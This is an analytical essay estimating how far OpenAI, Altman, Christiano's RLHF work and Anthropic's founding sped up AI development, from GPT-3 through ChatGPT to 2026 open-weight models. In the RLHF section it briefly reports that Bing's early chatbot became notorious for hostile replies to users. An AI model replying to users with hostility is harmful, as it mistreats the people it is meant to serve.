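An early sign that the second might be right came in April 2017, in OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*. Alec Radford, Ilya Sutskever and colleagues trained a network for a month to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although the training used no sentiment labels. With a little extra training on labelled examples, the system scored 91.8% on a standard sentiment test, against a previous best of 90.2%. It could match some older systems with only 11 labelled examples. The team suggested that training large predictors on large amounts of data might be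 a good approach in general, but reported that theirs did worse on long documents and on text unlike reviews.

### From the transformer to GPT-3

Two months later, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer to improve machine translation. Earlier networks processed a sentence one word at a time, which left most of a GPU's processors idle. A transformer processes all the words in a passage together during training, and a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from whichever other words are relevant to it. The team trained its English-to-French model in 3.5 days on eight GPUs, a small fraction of what the best earlier systems had needed.

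Radford and colleagues used this design for GPT-1 in June 2018. They first trained it to predict text and then adjusted it for each task with labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with about 15 times as many parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that the model learned from 40 gigabytes of internet text and could then do some translation, summarising and question answering without fine-tuning. It did these things badly, getting only 4% right on one test of factual questions.

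The next step was to find out what a much larger model would gain. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss followed a power law. For a model with plenty of text and training time:

Loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ number of parameters)^0.076

Each doubling of the parameters reduces the loss by about 5%, so going from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion should reduce it by about 30%. Similar laws held for the amount of text and computation, while the shape of the network (many thin layers or a few wide ones) hardly mattered. The team also calculated that with ten times the computation, one should make the model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study later showed that this was too little text.

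Nobody had a theory that explained the scaling law, and Kaplan and colleagues expected it to fail at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still treats such laws as local fits whose slope can change from one range to another. Training GPT-3 was risky even for people who trusted the law, because the model was more than 100 times larger than any used to fit it.

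Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that scaling had worked. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. On a trivia test it answered 64% of questions with no examples and 71% with some, which beat the best fine-tuned model under the same conditions. It was still poor at other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Participants in a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and text.

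### What Radford, Sutskever, Amodei and Kaplan contributed

The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors and a note on who did what. They wrote the note themselves and had good reason to be generous to one another, but it is more specific than most accounts of credit and was written before several of them left to found Anthropic.

Radford had worked on the idea the longest. *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1* traces it to Radford's earlier work training a network to generate pictures, then reusing what it had learned to classify other pictures. The same essay nicknames the Amazon review model "GPT-0". The note credits Radford with first demonstrating that language models can learn from examples in a prompt.

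Sutskever appears in the note as "an early advocate" of scaling this kind of model and an adviser to several of the people who built GPT-3. This fits the emails from 2017, in which he had come to think running big experiments quickly was most of what mattered. He had less to do with its design than Dario Amodei, who "designed and led the research" and helped write the software and run the training.

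Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, worked on the scaling laws with Sam McCandlish. According to the note, they were the first to predict that a giant language model would keep improving, and they used their laws to help choose its size and data. Amodei also guided that project. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says the rule of favouring larger models led to GPT-3, and the note supports this. The influence must have come through internal results, since the scaling laws paper and the GPT-3 paper were only four months apart.

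Much of the remaining work was engineering. Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann, Nick Ryder and others split the model across many machines, and six more people tuned OpenAI's clusters to run it. One participant in the workshop on large language models compared the effort to a particle accelerator experiment. No one on the list could have built GPT-3 alone, but Amodei's role looks the hardest to fill, because someone had to persuade a small company to put so much of its computing power into one model.

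### Who else had the pieces

The scaling laws were close to a multiple discovery. In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a study of how errors fall as training data grows. They used about 50 years of GPU time on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and found power laws in all four. For word prediction, the exponent was 0.066, so doubling the text reduced the error by about 4.5%. They also found that changing the network's design moved the curve up or down without making it steeper, and pointed out that such curves could be used to plan how much computing power to buy.

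Hestness and colleagues cite a 2016 Baidu paper on speech recognition, with Amodei as first author, that had already shown a power law between performance and the amount of training data. Amodei may have brought part of the idea to OpenAI, but researchers at Baidu kept pursuing it without him.

A group led from MIT came even closer in September 2019, four months before OpenAI's paper. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, proposed one formula for both model size and data:

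Error ≈ a × data^(−α) + b × parameters^(−β) + c

Here c is the error that no amount of scaling removes, and the other letters are constants fitted to each task. Rosenfeld and colleagues used models a sixteenth of the full size, trained on an eighth of the data, to predict the error of full-size models trained on all of it. Their predictions were off by less than 5% on average. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged both groups, and said that Rosenfeld's group made similar predictions to their own.

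If Kaplan and McCandlish had never studied scaling, researchers would still have had a usable scaling law, though over a narrower range. The MIT group's largest language model had 41 million parameters, and Baidu's experiments used networks that predate the transformer. Neither study showed how to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and data. Baidu's results also suggested that data should grow faster than the model, the reverse of OpenAI's advice.

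A power law alone is also a weak reason to spend a fortune on scaling. On Baidu's figures, halving the error in word prediction would take about 39,000 times as much text. On Kaplan's, halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Hestness and colleagues naturally concluded that researchers should look for ways to improve on the curve. OpenAI had seen GPT-2 do things that GPT-1 could not, so it had reason to think that a small drop in loss could accompany a large change in ability. Kaplan and colleagues made the same point. Baidu lacked the evidence for it, which came mainly from Radford's models.

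Large models were not unique to OpenAI either. The sizes below are those given by Brown and colleagues.

| Date | Model | Organisation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | 0.1 billion |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 0.3 billion |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8 billion |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
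| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |

All of these are dense models, which use every parameter on every word. Google researchers had built a sparse model with 100 billion parameters in 2017, but it used only a small fraction of them at a time, so it needed far less computation than a dense model of that size. Google also had a language model with more than a billion parameters in 2016, using an older design. Rafał Józefowicz, its lead author, then moved to OpenAI and helped build the Amazon review model.

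### Why Google did not move first

Google could easily have afforded to train GPT-3. In January 2020 it announced Meena, a chatbot with only 2.6 billion parameters, trained on conversations using roughly a third as much computation as GPT-3. Google was already spending a comparable amount on a single language model, but for a different purpose.

Part of the explanation is that Google had a good alternative. Its researchers fine-tuned models such as BERT and T5 for particular tasks, and for most of 2019 this worked much better than using a model without fine-tuning. On a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-2 scored 55 without fine-tuning, more than 35 points below the best system a year later. A company that wanted better search results or translations had little reason to prefer the worse method, and Google was willing to scale up the better one, as it did with T5. To choose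 the method without fine-tuning, Google's managers would have had to believe that the gap would close as models grew, and until GPT-3 their only evidence was OpenAI's curves.

Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told the researcher Ben Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to build something like GPT-3 first, but she was not sure it would have been a priority. She said GPT-3's results were impressive engineering but no great surprise, which suggests that some people at Google believed in scaling but could not direct the company's computers to it.

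DeepMind was slower for a different reason. Hassabis had doubts about learning from text alone. DeepMind did begin scaling up language models soon after Geoffrey Irving arrived in October 2019, before GPT-3 was public. But Irving came from OpenAI, and the GPT-3 paper thanks him for early discussions about scaling, so DeepMind's effort doesn't clearly show what would have happened without OpenAI.

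OpenAI had fewer products to protect and fewer projects to choose between, so it could put a large share of its computing power into one attempt. Because its leaders wanted to build AGI, they were more interested in a clumsy general system than an excellent specialised one. These advantages belonged to the organisation as much as to anyone in it.

### Cottier's study of GPT-3 and its successors

Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities provides the most detailed evidence on how quickly others followed. He spent about 500 hours on it and consulted about 30 people, more than half of whom had experience with large language models. He examined nine models in depth, including GPT-3. Seven were GPT-3-like in the strict sense that they were dense, learned to predict text, and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train.

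DeepMind finished Gopher, the first model better than GPT-3, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta published OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3, 23 months after the paper. DeepMind was probably more than seven months behind. Cottier's rough guess is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, well before OpenAI announced it, which would put about 14 months between the two finished models.

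| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including trials and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These are Cottier's central estimates. His 90% interval for GPT-3's total cost is $15 million to $130 million. The central figure is about 1.5 times OpenAI's total spending in 2017, so OpenAI could not have built GPT-3 while it relied on donors. It is a twentieth of what Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019.

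The main obstacle for most organisations that wanted a similar model was getting enough computing power, followed by finding experienced engineers. Cottier thought that four people with two years of experience could have built one with around $10 million for computing, but that only the best three to seven laboratories could have done it with $2 million. He was 85% confident that every developer that had succeeded by May 2022 was either a company with more than $10 million in capital or a group working with one.

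Google and DeepMind faced neither obstacle and lacked only the insight that such models were worth building. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3 as the most important factor that sped others up, ahead of donated computing power and free software. OpenAI deliberately made the GPT-3 paper dull, and public interest did not surge until July 2020, when early users posted examples of GPT-3 writing computer code.

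His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He started by asking when people would have expected a model that used as much computation. He combined three answers:

- **The average trend:** extending past growth in computation gave June 2022, or 25 months after GPT-3. This got a weight of 30%, because leading models usually lie above the average.
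- **A leading model:** allowing for a model ten times above the trend gave July 2020, a delay of two months, with a weight of 50%.
- **An expert's remark:** a researcher thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories forward by about a year. This got 20%.

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months. Cottier then cut this to six months, partly because of Turc's comments and partly because interest in language models had been growing quickly since 2018. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about the two companies' internal plans.

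The six-month estimate is therefore an informed judgement that started from a calculation. Cottier reused the same number to estimate the delay if OpenAI had not published its papers, so the match between the two estimates is not further evidence for either. He says that many of his figures could be wrong by a large factor and that he was generalising from a few cases.

One reply is that the study makes GPT-3 look harder to match than it was. On this view, EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, could have matched it but chose not to, and if volunteers could have done it, surely many companies could have too. EleutherAI released a 20-billion-parameter model in February 2022, built mostly by two people on computers that a cloud company lent them.

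Sid Black, who did the most work on that model, gave Cottier a different account. He put the chance that the team had enough skill at 40% to 50%, and said it had been short of GPUs. Cottier thought even this was optimistic, since the team never had to deal with the problems of a full-sized training run. EleutherAI was also trying to reproduce GPT-3 and took many of its settings from OpenAI's paper, so its success or failure shows how hard GPT-3 was to copy in 2022 but is little evidence of who would have tried such a thing in 2020.

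### Extending the trend in model size

Another way to estimate the delay is to calculate when the other companies would have reached 175 billion parameters if their models had kept growing at the pace they set before GPT-3. The calculation below is this report's own and uses the largest dense models from outside OpenAI.

Nvidia's model had 8 billion parameters in September 2019 and Microsoft's had 17 billion in February 2020, so the record size doubled about every 4.6 months. Growing from 17 billion to GPT-3's 175 billion takes 3.36 more doublings, or about 15.5 months. On this trend, a company other than OpenAI would have reached GPT-3's size around the end of May 2021, a year after OpenAI's paper.

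The date moves a long way if one chooses different models from the same list:

| Models used to set the pace | Doubling time | Date for 175 billion | Delay after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to Google's T5 | 2.2 months | July 2020 | 2 months |
| Google's BERT to Microsoft | 2.7 months | November 2020 | 6 months |
| Nvidia to Microsoft | 4.6 months | May 2021 | 12 months |
| Google's T5 to Microsoft | 6.4 months | November 2021 | 18 months |

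Two or three data points are too few to establish a trend, and each new record depended on someone deciding to spend more money. Companies could have stopped at 20 billion parameters because of the cost, or jumped to a much larger model, as OpenAI did. The South Korean company Naver announced a model with 204 billion parameters in May 2021, a date that exactly matches the main estimate. But Naver already knew what GPT-3 could do, so the match is very weak evidence for the estimate.

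A worse problem is that GPT-2 had already influenced the models in the trend. Nvidia based its model closely on GPT-2. OpenAI's review of the six months after GPT-2's release lists another such model, GROVER, which the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built by May 2019. Without OpenAI, the sequence from 8 to 17 billion parameters might have started later or grown more slowly. The calculation estimates the delay if OpenAI had stopped after GPT-2, so the estimated delay is too short for a world in which OpenAI never existed.

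Parameter count is also an imperfect measure of a model's ability. Training GPT-3 took only about 2.8 times as much computation as training Meena, Google's model from January 2020. If the largest training runs were growing fourfold each year, Google would have closed that gap in about nine months, by October 2020, though it would still have had to decide to train a general model.

### Removing one researcher, or the whole laboratory

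Kaplan's absence would probably have affected the date least. McCandlish would still have been at OpenAI, Baidu and MIT had published similar scaling laws, and GPT-2 had given OpenAI a reason to try a bigger model even without a formula. OpenAI might have moved more cautiously, training an intermediate model of perhaps 20 billion parameters first, and lost three to six months.

Losing Radford in 2016 would have mattered more. In 2015, Google researchers trained networks on text and then fine-tuned them, and in January 2018 a Google team used a one-directional transformer like GPT-1's. Someone would very likely have combined the two ideas within a year. It is less clear that they would have tested the model without fine-tuning, which seemed likely to give worse results. Six to 18 months seems a reasonable estimate of the delay to something like GPT-3.

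Sutskever and Amodei mattered more as backers of the idea. Without Sutskever, OpenAI would still have had other believers in computing power, such as Brockman. Without Amodei, it might have spent more of its budget on robots and games, where it already had large projects. Losing either man might have delayed GPT-3 by up to a year. These delays overlap, because any of the four could have done part of another's work.

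If OpenAI had never been founded, some of its researchers would have worked on the same questions elsewhere. Sutskever would probably have stayed at Google, where Amodei had also worked before joining OpenAI. They would have had better computers there but less say over how to use them. Without GPT-1 and GPT-2 as well as GPT-3, the delay would have been longer than Cottier's estimate of six months or the one year implied by the trend in model size. A fair guess is that somebody would have trained a general language model of GPT-3's ability one to three years later than OpenAI did. The delay would have been nearer one year if Google's work on Meena and T5 had led to such a model anyway, and nearer three if everyone had kept fine-tuning models for individual tasks. By then, cheaper chips would have made the model easier to build, and its makers might never have adopted the rule that led OpenAI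 to train such a large model on so little text.

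## How far ChatGPT's release sped up rivals

OpenAI offered GPT-3 mainly to software developers, so few other people used it. On 30 November 2022 it released ChatGPT, a free chat interface to an improved version of the model, and more than a million people signed up within days.

A public success can speed up rivals by showing them what is possible and by making it more expensive to wait. Suppose a company thinks that releasing a flawed chatbot would cost it $1 billion through damage to its reputation, while waiting a year would cost it $100 million in lost business, so it waits. If a rival's chatbot then attracts millions of users, waiting might cost $5 billion, and the company releases the same flawed product.

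The risk of waiting probably mattered more to Google, which had invented the transformer and built its own chatbots. Google learned little about the technology from ChatGPT but a lot about the demand for it. Investors had more to learn, since most had not followed the research.

### Two weeks in November

The earliest detailed account is a New York Times column by Kevin Roose, reprinted in full in Picciano's *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (2023). OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots. In mid-November its executives told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks, using an older model. Some executives feared that a rival would upstage OpenAI, and thought users' reactions would help improve GPT-4.

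Altman ordered ChatGPT's release after hearing rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, according to a June 2026 Reuters report carried by Inside Retail. OpenAI had at one point considered releasing its chatbot in March 2023. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman was already working on a chat interface, so Altman mainly influenced when it was released.

Altman may have been trying to beat Anthropic to a launch that was not imminent. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022, and later said it had held Claude back to do safety research. Neither account mentions a planned release date for Claude.

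ChatGPT's launch was in doubt until the night before. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled in an OpenAI podcast (2025) that Sutskever had asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. The host suggested that a product that missed a November launch would usually wait until February, though Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, thought OpenAI was more flexible than that.

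OpenAI's board had no part in the decision to release ChatGPT. Helen Toner, a former director, testified that the board learned of the launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). Shivon Zilis, also a former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about this (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Zilis has children with Musk, but her testimony agrees with Toner's.

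Without Altman's order, OpenAI would most likely have released a chatbot with GPT-4 in March 2023, three to four months after ChatGPT's actual release. Altman did not foresee what would follow. Staff called the launch a "low key research preview", and he told the company's Christmas party that the excitement would die down.

### What Google, Microsoft and investors did next

Roose reported that by early February 2023, Google had declared a "code red" and was rushing out more than a dozen AI products. Microsoft had agreed to a $10 billion deal with OpenAI, the Chinese company Baidu was preparing a chatbot for March, and Anthropic was in talks to raise $300 million. Roose's sources said ChatGPT had more than 30 million users. The bank UBS estimated 100 million from web traffic data, but Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, finds the lower figure more reliable.

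Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. In a demonstration two days later, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system (Bouchard). Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance" (Neuron Makers' *Code Red*). Google opened Bard to the public in March, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4.

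Later in 2023, Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind under Hassabis. Fortune (2026) attributes the merger to the rise of competitors such as ChatGPT and the need to pool computing power. The growing cost of training might eventually have led Google to merge them even without ChatGPT, but the two groups had been separate for nine years, and nothing suggests that a merger was close before ChatGPT's release.

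The dates alone cannot show how much later Google would have acted. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later, but that its chatbot still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google (NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*). In 2026 he again said that Google had held back its earlier system, LaMDA, because it was unreliable (Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai*).

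Pichai has an obvious reason to say that Google was nearly ready. Even if it was, a company with no competitor can delay a nearly finished product for a long time, because every remaining fault is a reason to wait. If no other company had released a popular chatbot, Google might have taken another six months to two years to release its own. But OpenAI already had GPT-4 and intended to release it, so Google would probably have faced similar pressure by the spring of 2023 even if Altman had not given his order.

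Without OpenAI, there would also have been no GPT-3, and most of Anthropic's founders would have been working somewhere else. The delay to a popular chatbot would then include the one to three years already estimated for a model like GPT-3, plus however long its owner hesitated to release it.

### Hassabis and the systems that stayed in the laboratory

In August 2025 Hassabis told The Guardian that, if he'd had his way, "we would have left it in the lab for longer". Dubach (2026) quotes this in *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, along with later remarks. In those, Hassabis said he would have approached the last stages of building AGI slowly and scientifically, in the manner of CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if that took a decade or two longer. In the meantime, he said, AI would have produced more tools like AlphaFold and perhaps cured cancer.

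Hassabis held this view before losing the lead. A few weeks before ChatGPT's release, he told Time that he advocated "not moving fast and breaking things" (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). He also says that DeepMind had "fairly equivalent systems" to ChatGPT at the time and chose not to release them. That claim is harder to check because outsiders could not use the systems.

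At least three organisations, Google, DeepMind and Anthropic, were therefore holding back chat systems. Caution was common in 2022, partly because earlier releases had gone badly. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped, and Meta had withdrawn another system, Galactica, after three days. Altman was unusual in being willing to release a chatbot even though he expected little from it and his chief scientist found half its answers inadequate.

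Hassabis's preference for restraint could have delayed chatbots by years only if every capable laboratory had shared it, because one laboratory releasing a good chatbot was enough to make the others hurry. Replacing Altman with someone as cautious as Hassabis might therefore have delayed the rush only until another company released a good chatbot.

Dubach argues that the race also diverted people from science. He estimates that AlphaFold 2 cost less than $1 million to train, so money was never the main obstacle, but skilled researchers were scarce and many went to work on chatbots. Hassabis sees some benefits, including faster progress and a public that has had time to get used to AI. He remained in charge of AlphaFold's successors as well as Google's chatbots, so his own laboratory was only partly diverted.

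### Training on human preferences

A model that has only learned to predict text is awkward to talk to. Asked a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. OpenAI made its models more helpful with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works in three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people rank them.
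2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts the rankings.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The usual way to connect scores with rankings is this formula:

Chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A scores two points more than B, the predicted chance is 88%. The advantage is that people only have to recognise a good answer, not write one. The main alternative, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate good answers that people have written or selected.

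Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a form of alignment research. After ChatGPT's success, some people who worried about AI risk blamed such work for the boom. Christiano defends it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues that researchers have to solve simple alignment problems before they can make progress on harder ones, and that they learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it. Several more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same ingredients as RLHF.

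He responds to the charge of hastening AI by arguing that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also thinks that leaving models less useful would have hidden their abilities for a while and then led to a more sudden jump. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent during those years, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

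Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He put ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and attributed most of its success to RLHF. Christiano thought the chat format and free access mattered more. He argued that people had not noticed how good language models had become and would have found out by the time of GPT-4 anyway.

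The available comparisons don't clearly show how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT. OpenAI trained one version of its model to imitate highly rated answers, and a later version, released only days before ChatGPT, with RLHF. Christiano had seen tests that showed a real but modest improvement from RLHF. One commenter found ChatGPT much better at dialogue than the imitation version, but the two may also have been trained on different text.

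Bing's chatbot, which outsiders guessed Microsoft had trained without RLHF, soon became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka took this as evidence that imitation could not produce a viable product. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself in a way that LaMDA and OpenAI's imitation version did not, and neither of those used RLHF. His reply considerably weakens Habryka's evidence. Still, another commenter suggested that RLHF might do more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones. If so, it mattered most to large companies like Google, which gave unreliability as their reason for waiting.

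Habryka and Christiano ended up closer than their opening positions suggest. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that and estimated that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly than usual toward AGI and that ChatGPT might have worsened the race between companies.

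These estimates date from the first months after the launch, before anyone knew how large the boom would be. Dubach reports that four technology companies planned to spend $610 billion to $665 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026 alone. If the whole boom came three to four months early because ChatGPT appeared in November instead of March, AGI would come at most 13 to 17 weeks early, about the top of Habryka's range. The true figure should be lower, because chip factories, power stations and much of the research did not all move forward by the same amount.

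Christiano's share is smaller still, because others at OpenAI wanted to do the same work. Dario Amodei, his manager, persuaded him to use real human feedback from the start instead of a simulation, and Geoffrey Irving arrived in 2017 already convinced that language models were the most important place to try it. Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if Christiano had warned him that it would help to sell AI. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at other companies that Christiano had not influenced. That is a reasonable demand, but it is hard to meet because researchers move between companies, as Irving did when he later joined DeepMind.

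Another critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's safety work achieved nothing either. Christiano answered that doing things sooner is the main effect anyone has in science. His position is coherent if RLHF had little commercial value before 2022, because safety researchers could then gain several years of experience with it while the boom came only days sooner. He conceded that most of the follow-up research he had hoped for did not work until models were about 100 times larger than he expected, so researchers would have lost less by waiting than he had thought.

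### How quickly followers caught up

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which anyone could download and run. According to Inside Retail, Amodei also moved Anthropic's researchers toward reasoning models in late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's success.

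*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures such gaps with an index that combines many tests. It counts back from the day an open-weight model became available to the first public closed model that scored at least as high.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

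On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its combined index, but Barry finds a wider gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison of 17 tests, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train for questions they have seen. On the tests in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, R1 never fully matched o1, and neither did any other open model in the next several months.

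Short gaps are good evidence that the leading company is replaceable as a supplier. If Anthropic had shut down in December 2026, people could still have used a model about as good as its best from three months earlier, and probably a better one from another closed laboratory. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier in private, so the gap between the laboratories themselves could be longer.

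The gaps are much weaker evidence that the followers would have made the same advances alone. Suppose a leader makes an advance every six months, and a follower copies each one three months later but would need nine months for each if it worked alone. The leader reaches its fourth advance after 24 months, and the follower alone would reach it after 36. Without the leader, that advance would come a year later, even though the measured gap is only three months.

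It is easier to judge whether rivals would have built something like ChatGPT on their own than something like o1, because several had built chatbots before they saw ChatGPT. For o1, it would help to know what DeepSeek and Anthropic had tried before September 2024 and how soon they expected it to work.

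## Whether founding Anthropic made the race worse or safer

Altman hurried ChatGPT's release because of a rumour about Anthropic, which was then less than two years old. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI hoping to make AI development more careful, and they were holding back their own chatbot at the time, but their company still made a rival move faster. Whether founding Anthropic made AI more or less dangerous depends on how such effects compare with the good the company did, and on what its founders would otherwise have done.

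### The split at OpenAI

Dario Amodei was a vice-president of research at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues. They included his sister Daniela, the GPT-3 engineers Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, the scaling-laws researchers Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, and Jack Clark, who had run OpenAI's policy work.

In a book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao traces the split to distrust of Altman. Several members of the group complained to the board that he had let opponents of the Microsoft deal and of GPT-3's release think they had a say until it was too late. Hao says the dispute was also about power, because Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed. The group felt it had to leave quickly because, if the scaling laws held, a competitive model would cost more every year and a new company would soon be unable to afford one.

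The founders' impact depends on what they would have done instead. If they had stayed at OpenAI, it would have kept much of the team behind GPT-3, so founding Anthropic may have slowed OpenAI down. If they had left for universities or a small research institute, OpenAI would have lost them anyway and the race would have had one fewer competitor. Given how badly they got on with Altman, most of them would probably have left within a year or two.

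### The founders' argument

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company set out to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. That is a counterfactual claim, and it needs roughly five premises:

1. Other people will build powerful AI at about the same time even if this group does not. **(This premise rests on replaceability.)**
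2. The danger depends heavily on how developers train, test and restrain their models.
3. The most useful safety research requires access to the most capable models.
4. A careful company at the frontier can get rivals to copy its precautions and governments to require them.
5. Commercial pressure will not make that company as careless as its rivals.

Someone else would very likely have built powerful AI eventually. But the argument for founding Anthropic also depends on the founders not having brought it much closer, and Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He must therefore think the gains in safety are worth more than the lost time.

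He calls the influence he hopes Anthropic will have on rivals a "race to the top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but he names no company or practice, so outsiders can't check his account.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to superintelligence to set an example also induces others to race. Amodei concedes that setting an example works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for being first.

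### The case against

One critic calls Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists" and begins the argument with their work at OpenAI. According to Hao, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips Microsoft was about to deliver, while some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. He hoped to get far enough ahead that OpenAI could delay release and make the model safe. OpenAI then published the method and sold access to the model within months. The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

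That guess is near the top of the one to three years that seems reasonable for GPT-3, and it concerns a different decision from founding Anthropic. GPT-3 was already public by 2021 and would have remained so if Anthropic had never been founded. The episode is more useful as evidence about the founders' judgement, because they had already tried to get ahead to gain time for safety, and they lost control of the release.

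Anthropic began cautiously. In March 2023 the company said it generally did not publish work that would improve AI's capabilities, to avoid speeding up progress. The following month TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a model ten times as capable as any then available, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months. In July 2023 its chatbot could take in 100,000 tokens of text at once, about three times as many as ChatGPT. In October 2024 it was early to release a model that could operate a computer by itself. Even a critic of the company doesn't consider these two features major advances, so Anthropic probably added more commercial pressure than new technology in those years.

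By 2026 Anthropic was setting the pace. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI could increasingly help build its successors, and that this was starting to happen at Anthropic. This is hard to reconcile with the company's 2023 statement. But he also wrote that the same was happening across the industry. If he is right, the field would have sped up without Anthropic too, though perhaps somewhat later.

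A defender of the founders replied to the critic that scaling language models early had made AI safer, because starting later, with a larger hardware overhang, would have made progress more abrupt. The critic answered that the boom itself had led Nvidia to invest more in chips. Both points have some force, but the overhang argument justifies GPT-3 more than Anthropic, since Google and OpenAI were already using the available chips for language models by 2021. The two eventually agreed that they differed on whether safety research on current models can work at all. Someone who thinks it cannot would see almost no benefit from a frontier lab to make up for the time lost by speeding up AI.

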